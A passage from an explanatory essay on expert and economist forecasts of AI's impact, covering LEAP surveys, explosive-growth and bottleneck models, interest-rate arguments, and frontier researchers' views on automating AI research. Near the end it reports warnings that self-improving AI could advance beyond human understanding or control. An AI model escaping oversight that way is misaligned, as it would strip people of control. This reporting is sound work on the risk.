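Many individuals changed their answers much more than these averages. Of the people who answered twice, 15% raised their expected level by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. Each level stands for a tenfold difference in impact, so about a quarter of them changed their estimate by more than a factor of ten in less than a year. Some must have learned something that changed their view, but such large changes in both directions also suggest that many people's answers are not very firm.

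An average level also gives a misleading idea of the expected impact. Suppose a technology of level 8 has an impact of 1 unit, so that level 9 means 10 units and level 10 means 100. The experts' probabilities in 2026 then imply an expected impact of

0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 = 13.75 units,

and the lower levels add almost nothing. That is about fourteen times the impact of electricity, although the mean level is close to 8. Level 10 supplies 11 of the units, or 80%, despite its probability of only 11%. Nobody has measured whether agriculture really mattered ten times as much as electricity, so the 13.75 is only an illustration. But it shows how someone could think AI will probably be another electricity and still consider the less likely outcomes more important to prepare for.

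### The impact question ends before most experts expect AGI

The year 2040 matters a good deal to these results, because many of the experts do not expect AGI by then. In the spring 2026 survey, LEAP counted a system as AGI if it was commercially available and met two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (better than nine in ten of their peers, by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
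- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

LEAP asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panelists would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. The experts' median forecast for when this would happen, assuming it does, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047.

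Multiplying these conditional chances by the 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. This is a rough calculation, and the same caution applies as for ESPAI.

In 2023, ESPAI's respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, even though HLMI is harder to achieve because it includes physical tasks and has to cost less than human workers. Part of the difference may arise because LEAP includes economists and policy experts. LEAP's experts also had to forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which may be years after it is built.

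A panelist who expects AGI in 2055 and believes it will remake civilization could therefore put AI at level 8 in 2040 and level 10 in 2070. LEAP's low figure for level 10 is good evidence about what the experts expect over the next fourteen years, but much weaker evidence about the claim that AI will eventually bring a transition of that scale.

### What rapid progress would bring

In a survey that ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026, LEAP asked what would happen to health, wealth and happiness if AI progress by 2030 was slow or rapid. In the rapid scenario, which LEAP described in its first survey, AI competes with the best human minds by the end of 2030 and can surpass them. It can shorten years of research to days, weeks or months, outperform every freelance software engineer, and invent cancer cures tailored to a patient. Household robots can wash the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home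 in the world.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's answers:

| | Recent level | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million in 2050 | 500,000 in 2050 |
| US life expectancy | 79 years | 85 years in 2100 | 95 years in 2100 |

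More than a million fewer deaths a year would be an enormous benefit, but some of the forecasts are strikingly ordinary. US life expectancy rose by 13 years between 1946 and 2023. The median expert expects it to rise by another 16 years by 2100, even if AI begins to outdo the best human scientists around 2030. That is only about a fifth faster than over the previous 77 years.

If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, more than double their recent rate but far below the 30% often used to define explosive growth.

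Forecasters expect life satisfaction to change little. The world average on a 0-to-10 scale was 5.44 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6, whether AI advances quickly or slowly. They pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had changed it much. Some also worried that the gains from AI would not be widely shared, or that AI would leave people without a sense of purpose.

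One possible explanation for these modest numbers is that the experts think what AI can do matters less than what hospitals, governments and families do with it. Many of the experts wrote that deaths from infectious diseases stay high more because of poverty and inadequate health systems than because of a lack of treatments. This would be a serious argument against the strong reading, because much faster research would not necessarily bring much faster change in people's lives.

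But the forecasters may also have started from the historical trend and adjusted it too little. LEAP provides past figures with its questions where it can, which helps people avoid careless answers but also makes it tempting to extend the trend. Someone who really pictured a machine inventing cures in days might have asked why people would still die at 95. The published medians don't show which explanation is right.

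### When a share of votes became a chance

LEAP's first survey also asked about the speed of AI progress, and the answers to that question need the most care to interpret. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues initially reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

The experts had answered a different question. LEAP had asked what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. A critic writing under a pseudonym, following up another reader's objection, argued that such an answer cannot be read as a probability. An example shows why. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She thinks that 90% of the panel would recognize it if it came, and that 15% would choose "rapid" even if it did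 not. The share she should expect is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%,

which is half as high again as her own estimate of the chance. Her best answer also depends on how LEAP scores it. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, she should give the average, 30%. If it grows in simple proportion to the error, she should give the more likely of her two outcomes, 15%. Neither answer is 20%, and nobody who saw only her answer could work back to it.

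Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The critic suspected that many panelists had instead given their own probability of rapid progress, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so, so the 23% probably combines answers to different questions.

In November 2025 the institute corrected the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the world. The team also defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may well disagree about how fast AI has advanced, so a question about progress itself would have no agreed answer. They said that a vote can be counted and forecasters can be rewarded for predicting it. The critic accepted this as a good reason to include some such questions, but wanted LEAP to ask for people's own probabilities as well.

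Another objection was that panelists could not choose anything slower than the "slow" scenario, which already included household robots that make coffee and load a dishwasher. The person who first spotted the problem with the wording thought even that scenario was very unlikely by 2030. But one of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought AI had already reached it.

The problem with votes doesn't affect the impact question, because respondents gave a probability for each level. It partly affects the AGI question, because respondents also gave a probability there, but for a majority vote by the panel rather than for AGI itself.

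A later survey also drew a complaint against the institute from Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to the word "bullish" for superforecasters' views on when AI would match them at forecasting, and argues that the full report was more nuanced than the published summary.

### Does level 8 mean the same to everyone?

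LEAP told its panelists that it would never settle the impact question because the question is "inherently subjective", so LEAP cannot reward them for accuracy. Their answers also depend on how they understand a handful of examples.

The panelists' explanations show that they understood the scale differently. Some of those who expected a small impact put the AI of 2025 at level 5 or 6 and described it as an extension of the internet. Many who expected a large impact thought it had already reached level 7, and a few argued that it had reached level 8 in rich countries because it was disrupting education and changing energy planning and relations between states. Since panelists could differ by two or three levels about technology that already existed, some of their disagreement about 2040 must come from the scale rather than from their views of the future.

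The examples are open to dispute. Silver puts electricity, automobiles and the internet all at level 8, but electricity easily beat the other two in informal online polls run by Zvi. Someone who thinks of cars when choosing level 8 is therefore predicting a smaller change than someone who thinks of electricity. The highest levels are even harder to compare. Agriculture took thousands of years to spread, and the Industrial Revolution was a long series of inventions and social changes, while the question covers AI only up to 2040. It does not make clear whether AI should be compared with everything agriculture eventually did or with what it had done after a few decades.

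LEAP also asked about "net" impact. A panelist who expects huge benefits and equally huge harms could read "net" to mean that the two cancel out and choose a low level, or ignore the word and choose a high one.

Zvi finds it hard to imagine AI reaching level 9 without soon reaching level 10, since machines capable of changing history that much would probably help to build machines smarter than people. He also thinks AI will reach level 8 even if it hardly improves, because people will find more uses for what already exists. In 2026, however, LEAP's experts gave level 9 more than twice the probability of level 10, and they gave a 30% probability to outcomes smaller than electricity. They may doubt that AI will go on to improve itself, or they may be treating the levels as steps in size without thinking about how AI would get from one to the next.

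LEAP could reduce the ambiguity by asking each panelist to rate familiar technologies, such as the smartphone, antibiotics and nuclear weapons, on the same scale. Researchers could then see whether a panelist who gives AI an 8 expects it to matter more or less than antibiotics. Until then, the changes over time are more reliable than the levels. A panelist who set a low bar for level 8 in 2025 probably set a similar one in 2026, so differences in how panelists read the scale are unlikely to explain the rise among those who answered twice.

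## Do economists expect a break in growth?

LEAP will never settle its question about AI's impact, because nobody can measure whether a technology mattered as much as agriculture did. Governments do measure economic growth, every quarter, so a forecast of growth can turn out right or wrong. That makes growth the most measurable form of the transition claim. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. If GDP grows at a rate g, it doubles in

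ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

years. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year over the past two decades, at which rate output doubles in 35 years. At 5% it doubles in 14 years, and at 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth, in 2.6 years. An economy growing at 30% would double almost twice before a child born today started school.

Growth does not capture every kind of transition. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as expecting growth of about 5% a year until the moment when "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". That would be the largest change in human history, yet growth statistics would show no explosion beforehand. Forecasts of ordinary growth are therefore evidence against the strong reading of the claim, but not against every way AI could transform the world.

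### Growth with and without rapid AI progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey of economists on this subject. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Respondents forecast the average annual growth of US GDP, after inflation, for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. They gave one forecast based on everything they expected to happen, and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

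In the rapid scenario, which is much like LEAP's, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, but an ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a human.

| Median forecast of annual US growth | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
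| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario an average chance of 14% and the moderate one 47%, so on average they thought it likely that AI would improve a great deal by 2030. Yet their overall growth forecast is barely above the recent rate of 2.4%. The forecast is more optimistic than that comparison suggests, because an aging population would otherwise slow growth. Two official long-run projections put growth in the late 2040s at 1.3% and 1.6%, about a percentage point lower.

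Even the forecasts that assume rapid AI progress stay within the range of past growth. US growth averaged 4.06% from 1951 to 1973, higher than the median economist expects after AI has overtaken people at most tasks. An extra percentage point of growth would still make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast. But as Karger and colleagues point out, no group's median growth forecast came close to 30%.

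The economists' forecasts were also surprisingly close together. Assuming rapid AI progress, the middle half of their forecasts for annual growth in the late 2040s ran from 3.0% to 4.5%. At least three-quarters of them therefore gave a central forecast of 4.5% or less, which counts against the strong reading even under the assumption that most favors it. AI specialists were much more divided. The middle half of their forecasts ran from 3.1% to 10%, so about a quarter expected growth of at least 10%, which would double the economy at least every seven years or so.

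Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist was quite uncertain about growth in the late 2040s, giving a one-in-ten chance that it would be 7% or more and the same chance that it would be 1% or less.

Economists' most common reason for expecting so little was that technologies can take decades to raise productivity, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. Others cited trade wars, falling immigration and shortages of chips and power stations. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. Respondents with the highest forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles. A few thought US GDP might stop being a useful measure, because it is unclear whether production in outer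 space would count.

Delay explains the forecasts for 2025–2029 better than it explains those for fifteen to twenty years after AI overtakes people. Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents may have stuck too closely to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. Carelessness is probably not the problem, since the team paid experts $100 an hour and the survey took eight hours on average. The makeup of the sample may be a problem. The team contacted 4,866 economists and AI specialists and ended up with 121, or 2.5%, and only two of the 69 economists came from its list of especially well-known ones.

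### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues concluded that economists disagree mainly about AI's economic effects. They tested whether the gap between cautious economists and AI optimists comes from disagreement about how capable AI will become, rather than about the economics, by splitting the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 into parts. Disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress accounted for 0.3%, and disagreement about what growth would be at a given level of progress accounted for 16%. The remaining 84% or so was each economist's own uncertainty.

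But the first figure was bound to be small. If an economist thinks rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 7% to 20% adds only 0.13 points to the overall forecast. Disagreement about AI would matter far more among people who thought rapid progress would bring growth of 30%. The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress could have quite different AI systems in mind for 2049, and the method would count this as a disagreement about economics.

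LEAP put a shorter version of the same questions to 231 experts in February and March 2026, which makes it possible to compare economists with computer scientists. Karger and colleagues report both groups' forecasts for 2045–2049:

| | Number of experts | Overall median (middle half) | Median with rapid AI progress (middle half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 54 | 3.0% (2.2–3.4%) | 4.0% (3.1–5.6%) |
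| Computer scientists | 51 | 3.0% (2.2–5.0%) | 5.5% (3.8–10.0%) |
| Industry and policy experts | 126 | 3.0% (2.5–5.0%) | 6.0% (3.7–11.1%) |

The median economist and the median computer scientist on the panel give the same overall growth forecast, and neither expects explosive growth by mid-century. The fields differ more in how many people expect unusual growth and in what they think rapid AI progress would bring.

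Faster technological progress doesn't necessarily produce equally fast economic growth. This may partly explain why these results seem hard to reconcile with ESPAI, in which the median AI researcher gave an 80% chance of dramatically faster technological progress within thirty years of HLMI. Timing also matters. In LEAP's later survey on AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute found a median arrival date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century, so an overall growth forecast for 2045–2049 is mostly a forecast of the years before AGI.

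When LEAP surveyed experts about growth again in the summer of 2026, the median expert forecast 5% growth for advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. For emerging and developing economies, the median forecast was close to 6%, about what they achieved in the 2000s. Some respondents expected robots to bring manufacturing back to rich countries, so that poorer ones could no longer industrialize as they have in the past. On that view, a large part of humanity would see no break in growth.

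### What well-known economists call "substantial"

The larger survey included few famous economists, but the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center regularly polls panels of prominent American and European economists, including several Nobel laureates. In late 2025, its poll *AI and Growth* asked whether adopting AI would bring "a substantial increase" in the growth rate of inflation-adjusted income per person in the US and Western Europe within a decade.

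| | US panel | European panel |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 4% | 2% |
| Agree | 42% | 42% |
| Uncertain | 47% | 50% |
| Disagree | 8% | 6% |

The center weights each answer by the economist's confidence, so these figures are not simple shares of people. Few economists rejected the statement, but neither panel had a majority for it.

"Substantial" means something much smaller here than in talk of a singularity, so an economist can agree with the poll's statement and still consider the strong reading absurd. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, agreed with the statement and commented to the Kent Clark Center that AI would more likely than not raise productivity growth by half a percentage point or more. Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics cited a range of 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points and called it significant. Adding half a percentage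 point to growth of 2% shortens the doubling time from 35 years to 28.

An earlier poll, the Kent Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth* from 2023, asked whether AI would have a substantially bigger effect on growth over two decades than the internet had over the previous two. Of the 38 American economists who answered, 8 agreed, 5 disagreed and 25 were uncertain. Richard Thaler, who disagreed, wondered why AI should "move the needle" if the internet and smartphones together had not.

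In the European version of *AI and Productivity Growth*, Nicholas Bloom of Stanford was the only panelist on either side of the Atlantic to disagree strongly that AI would raise growth substantially. He argued that growth has slowed since the 1950s despite many amazing inventions, and that ten years is too short for any invention to change GDP. His point about speed is weak because the question concerned growth in the two decades after those ten years. The long slowdown is a more serious objection because it shows that growth can slow even as impressive technologies appear.

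### Why replacing workers could make growth explode

The case for explosive growth starts from a limit on ordinary economies. A country can build more factories, but it cannot build more workers. As each worker gets more equipment, another machine adds less and less, so investment alone cannot keep raising growth. If machines could do everything workers do, investment would increase the workforce as well, and that limit would disappear. In the simplest model, output then grows at the rate

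g = i × a − d,

where i is the share of output that people reinvest in machines, a is what a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, and d is the share of machines that wears out. Suppose people reinvest 40% of output, each dollar of machines produces a dollar's worth of goods a year, and a tenth of the machines wears out. Growth is 0.4 × 1 − 0.1, or 30% a year. If a dollar of machines produced only a third of a dollar, growth would be about 3%. So replacing workers is not enough by itself, and the machines also have to be productive for what they cost.

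New discoveries could speed up growth because any number of factories can use the same one. If discoveries raised a in the example from 1 to 2, growth would rise to 70%. The larger economy could then support more machine researchers, who would make further discoveries, and the growth rate would keep rising. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek in which automating both production and research can have this result.

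History offers some support for expecting a break. Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* describes a talk on the long record of output per person, which rose very slowly for millennia and then steeply after the Industrial Revolution. Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report made growth of 30% a standard benchmark, argued that there was once a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people. The loop weakened when families in richer societies chose to have fewer children, and AI workers could restore it. But the early part of the historical record rests on rough guesses about ancient populations and incomes, and growth in the richest countries has not accelerated for well over half a century.

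Even people who take the argument seriously are uncertain about the result. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the case in 2024 and, according to Karger and colleagues, put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labor. Their reasons for doubt included regulation, physical limits and failures to control AI.

### Small shares

Daron Acemoglu of MIT reaches a very different number by asking which tasks AI can profitably take over in the near future. If those tasks make up 5% of the economy and AI makes them 15% cheaper, to take invented figures, the total gain in productivity is

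0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075,

or 0.75%. Spread over ten years, that is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Karger and colleagues give Acemoglu's own 2024 estimate as about 0.07 points a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* converts his study into 0.12 points of extra GDP growth, which would make the economy about 1% larger after a decade.

The method's result depends on the shares that go into it. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also starting from the share of tasks that AI can profitably automate, arrived at 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure. More importantly, his estimate concerns AI that companies could realistically adopt soon. In his comment for the Kent Clark Center poll, he wrote that the applications needed for substantial growth "aren't around yet". He could be right about that even if the models of explosive growth are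 right about machines that replace nearly all labor.

### The mathematics of bottlenecks

The bottleneck argument is a deeper challenge, because it applies even to AI that does most tasks perfectly. If AI did all of a hospital's paperwork, patients would still have to wait for surgeons. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones formalized this argument in a well-known 2019 paper on AI and growth. In their model, automation can speed up growth, but the tasks that remain hard to improve limit it and absorb a rising share of spending.

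Economists often describe an economy of this kind with the following equation:

Y = (s × x^ρ + (1 − s) × y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, s is the share of tasks that AI can do, x is how much of each of those tasks gets done, and y is how much of each other task gets done. The exponent ρ describes how well one kind of task can make up for the other. When ρ is below 0, the tasks are complements, like a car's engine and wheels, so doing more of one kind is of little use without more of the other.

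At the start, x and y are both 1, so output is 1. Then AI makes its tasks free, and x grows without limit. Because ρ is negative, x^ρ shrinks toward zero, which leaves a maximum of

Y = (1 − s)^(1/ρ).

With ρ = −1, freeing half of all tasks gives 0.5^(−1) = 2, so unlimited free labor in half the economy only doubles output. Freeing 90% of tasks raises it tenfold. Other values of ρ give very different limits:

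| Share of tasks that becomes free | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 | ρ = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 10 times | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 100 times | 4.6 times |

No one has measured the number that determines which column applies to an economy with human-level AI, so anyone who is sure of explosive growth or stagnation is assuming its value.

In economists' forecasts, rapid AI progress makes the US economy about 25% larger by 2050. Under the equation with ρ = −1, AI would have that effect by making just a fifth of all tasks free, which hardly fits a scenario where it surpasses people at most of them. With ρ = −3, it would need to make about half of them free. The comparison is loose because the economists' overall forecast already includes some AI progress, but it suggests that they expect either severe bottlenecks or very slow adoption.

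The formula assumes that the amount of work on the remaining tasks stays fixed. In practice, many people whose jobs AI took over would move to those tasks. If all of them did so and were equally good at the new work, y would rise to 1/(1 − s), and the maximum would become (1 − s)^(1/ρ − 1). With ρ = −1, automating half the tasks would then raise output fourfold, and automating 90% would raise it a hundredfold. The formula also leaves out new equipment and better methods for the remaining tasks, and it treats s as constant. If AI eventually learns to do every task, the bottleneck disappears and output has no maximum. But people may invent new tasks that they want only other people to do, and AI labor will never be completely free, since it needs chips and electricity.

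Even if bottlenecks limit the eventual size of the economy, it could still grow explosively before reaching that limit. An economy that can grow only tenfold could do so in less than nine years at 30% a year, and then slow down.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, proposed checking the data for early signs of a singularity. In a 2021 paper, he reasoned that if machines were becoming good substitutes for labor, productivity growth should be speeding up and the share of income going to owners of capital should be rising toward 100%. From these and other tests, he concluded that a singularity was not near. He was the only member of the Kent Clark Center's American panel to disagree with its 2023 statement about faster growth.

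His data predate the current generation of AI, so his verdict is out of date even if his tests are sound. The tests are also better at detecting a gradual approach than a sudden one. If AI cannot do the last few essential tasks until a particular year, capital's share might show little sign of a break in growth until shortly before it happens.

Workers received about 55% of US economic output in 2025. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the median economist expected this share to fall to 45% by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, and the median AI specialist expected 40%. Either would be a very large shift of income away from workers. But the share should approach zero if machines replace nearly all labor, so even the AI specialists seem to expect that people will still be doing a lot of valuable work.

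### What interest rates are said to imply

Investors bet money on the future, so their expectations may show up in prices. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that expecting transformative AI soon should raise interest rates. People who think they will be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and people who think everyone will be dead have no reason to save at all. Either belief should make lenders demand more. A standard equation for the interest rate after inflation is

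r = δ + γ × g,

where δ measures impatience, g is expected growth in people's spending, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to someone who is getting richer. If δ is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. Long-term rates were nowhere near that when they wrote, so they inferred that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades.

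One reply is that investors may not have thought about it. Those who have can bet against the rest, but a bet that takes twenty years to pay off ties up their money and can ruin them if they are right about the outcome but wrong about the date. Another reply is that the equation depends on what savers expect for themselves, not on average growth. Someone who expects AI to take their job and enrich the owners of data centers has a strong reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down.

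The argument is fairly good evidence that most investors did not expect explosive growth for everyone, but much weaker evidence that they expected little change. A rise in interest rates would not settle what investors expect either, because government debt or heavy borrowing to build data centers could also cause one.

### The effect on growth so far

Karger and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that AI's effect on the whole economy was still hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. They report that US total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labor and equipment do not explain, rose about 1% a year on average in the five years to 2025. The computer boom of the late 1990s arguably added 0.65 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the same measure. The signs of change are clearer for some groups of workers. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson,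 Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen that found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms had adopted generative AI, so something else may have caused it.

Growth figures can also rise just because companies are building AI infrastructure. According to the Kent Clark Center, the largest technology companies plan to spend around $5 trillion on it by 2030. This spending can raise GDP before AI makes anyone more productive, whereas the models of explosive growth are about what AI produces. AI could begin to replace many workers only after the construction boom has ended.

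Productivity statistics may also be slow to reflect the change. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago told the Kent Clark Center that the first measured gains would probably understate the true gains, and that later figures would overstate them. Companies adopting a new technology spend heavily on training and reorganization, which the statistics record mostly as costs rather than investment. This is a reasonable explanation for weak figures so far, but each further year of them would make it less convincing.

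Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, describe widely different scenarios for 2030. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to US growth by then. In their extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP grows by 15% a year. That is more than four times the growth the median economist expects in the late 2020s if AI progress is rapid. They present the scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts, but it will be clear in about four years whether growth has reached 15%.

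## What do people closest to frontier AI expect, and why do they disagree?

Staff of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, make up a small part of most of the surveys described so far. They see new systems months before the public does, but many also own shares in these companies, so there are reasons both to trust and to discount their expectations. Their public statements, and those of the researchers around them, are mostly about the intelligence explosion, so they bear mainly on the strong reading of the transition claim.

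### Twenty-five researchers on automating their own work

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers whether AI would come to do AI research and what would follow. They found seven through papers on the subject and eight through workshops at two leading machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier participants and through professional contacts, some of them made in a training program for AI safety researchers. Seven participants worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere.

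Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because it would make every other risk arrive sooner. Sixteen doubted that growth would become explosive, citing technical limits such as a shortage of computing power, so at least 11 held both views (20 + 16 − 25). Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could keep improving itself.

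Most of the company researchers saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. One former company researcher said that people inside the companies remember that the objections raised two and four years ago turned out to be false. A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some participants pointed out that people who believe in this path tend to leave universities for the companies, so the belief may lead people to work at a company as well as result from working there.

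The divide had exceptions on both sides. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher thought the change would be gradual and had already begun. Views may also differ by region, so the apparent insider view may partly be a Silicon Valley view. A professor in China reported that Chinese companies focus mainly on applications and that people on Chinese social media consider an explosion years away at best.

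The comparison can only be suggestive because it covers just seven company researchers and nine academics. The sample was not random, only 14% of those invited took part, and one author alone developed the categories for the answers. The team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to classify each person's position for the charts comparing the groups. Field and colleagues make no claim about a consensus.

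### Safety leaders agree on the date but not on the danger

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of efforts to prevent human extinction and similar catastrophes, surveyed people planning to attend. Fifty-nine allowed the organizers to publish their answers. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used it.

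The median safety leader gave AGI a 50% chance of existing by 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. LEAP's experts gave a median year of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work. Several of the safety leaders said that physical jobs had pushed their dates later, so the gap would probably be more than 17 years if both groups used the same definition.

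The leaders agreed far less about danger. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would become extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%, but individual answers ran from 5% to 95%. Their agreement on the date partly reflects who was surveyed, since people who expect AGI in 2100 have less reason to spend their careers preparing for it now. One critic complained that the organizers had chosen attendees partly for sharing a set of ideas, and had given them memos promoting some of those ideas. The organizers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The survey had no question about how quickly anything would change after AGI.

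### What two public warnings assert

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to the statement, the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and there is "a real risk" that AI will then advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signers say it is hard to predict how much this automation would speed up AI progress, and they ask the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace.

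The comments that some signers added show how widely their views differ. Laura Weidinger of Google reasoned from the possibility that AI will be as transformational as electricity, which is the weak reading of the transition claim. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a race toward an intelligence explosion and compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Both could sign because the statement gives no date or size for the change. As with the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, the signatures show support for a precaution, not how likely the signers think the danger is.

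A more detailed warning followed in September, when Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argued in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that automating AI research and development (R&D) could compress years of progress into months or less. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, an economist and a philosopher. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity, not on behalf of their employers.

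*"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that the 22 authors call an intelligence explosion far from certain. Yet the article also says that, in their view, AI that can automate its own improvement "will create" an explosion. Read alone, that line suggests a forecast they did not make. None of these four sources shows that frontier researchers, as a group, expect an intelligence explosion.

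### Inside knowledge and self-interest

Insiders may come to know even more than outsiders about frontier AI. Half of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected AI companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use. Outsiders would then learn about the early stages of an intelligence explosion mainly from people with a financial interest in it.

The people closest to frontier AI have obvious reasons to exaggerate, since a company that may be about to automate all research is worth more to investors than one that sells a useful chatbot. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) questions whether any company would advertise a product by how much damage it could do, and he has the impression that many of the employees who raise the alarm are sincere. But a sincere warning can still serve a company's interests.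 Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) urges readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not to let it be used as cover for entrenching American AI companies.

Other groups have interests too. Safety organizations would lose donors if the danger proved imaginary. The academics in Field's interviews described a culture that rewards criticism and punishes speculation, and one company researcher said people at universities feared losing funding if they discussed the subject.

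A motive for holding a belief makes the belief weaker evidence, though not false, because the person might have held it whether or not it was true. But LEAP found few differences between industry experts and the rest, and the 22 authors include academics with no job at an AI company. Hinton left Google before he became one of the most outspoken people on the dangers of AI. So employment at an AI company can't explain all of the concern, though it might explain why company researchers are more confident than academics.

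### How AI research could feed on itself

The 22-author paper argues from current developments. Anthropic reported that its AI systems did 1% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. Stan reports that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

Training a top researcher takes many years, but a company with one AI system of that quality can run as many copies as its computers allow. A few thousand people now do frontier AI research. If AI at the level of the best of them cost about as much to run as today's leading models, a leading company could already support the equivalent of millions of them, according to Dong Jing's account for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026). This larger workforce would then build better AI, which would expand the workforce again.

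Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Economists describe this with a number r, the returns to research effort. In the usual model, r is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency whenever the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose that doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the AI workforce. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but twice as many researchers supply it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

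2^(1/r − 1).

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Doublings until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | Never happens |
| 1 | The same | Never happens |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 20 |
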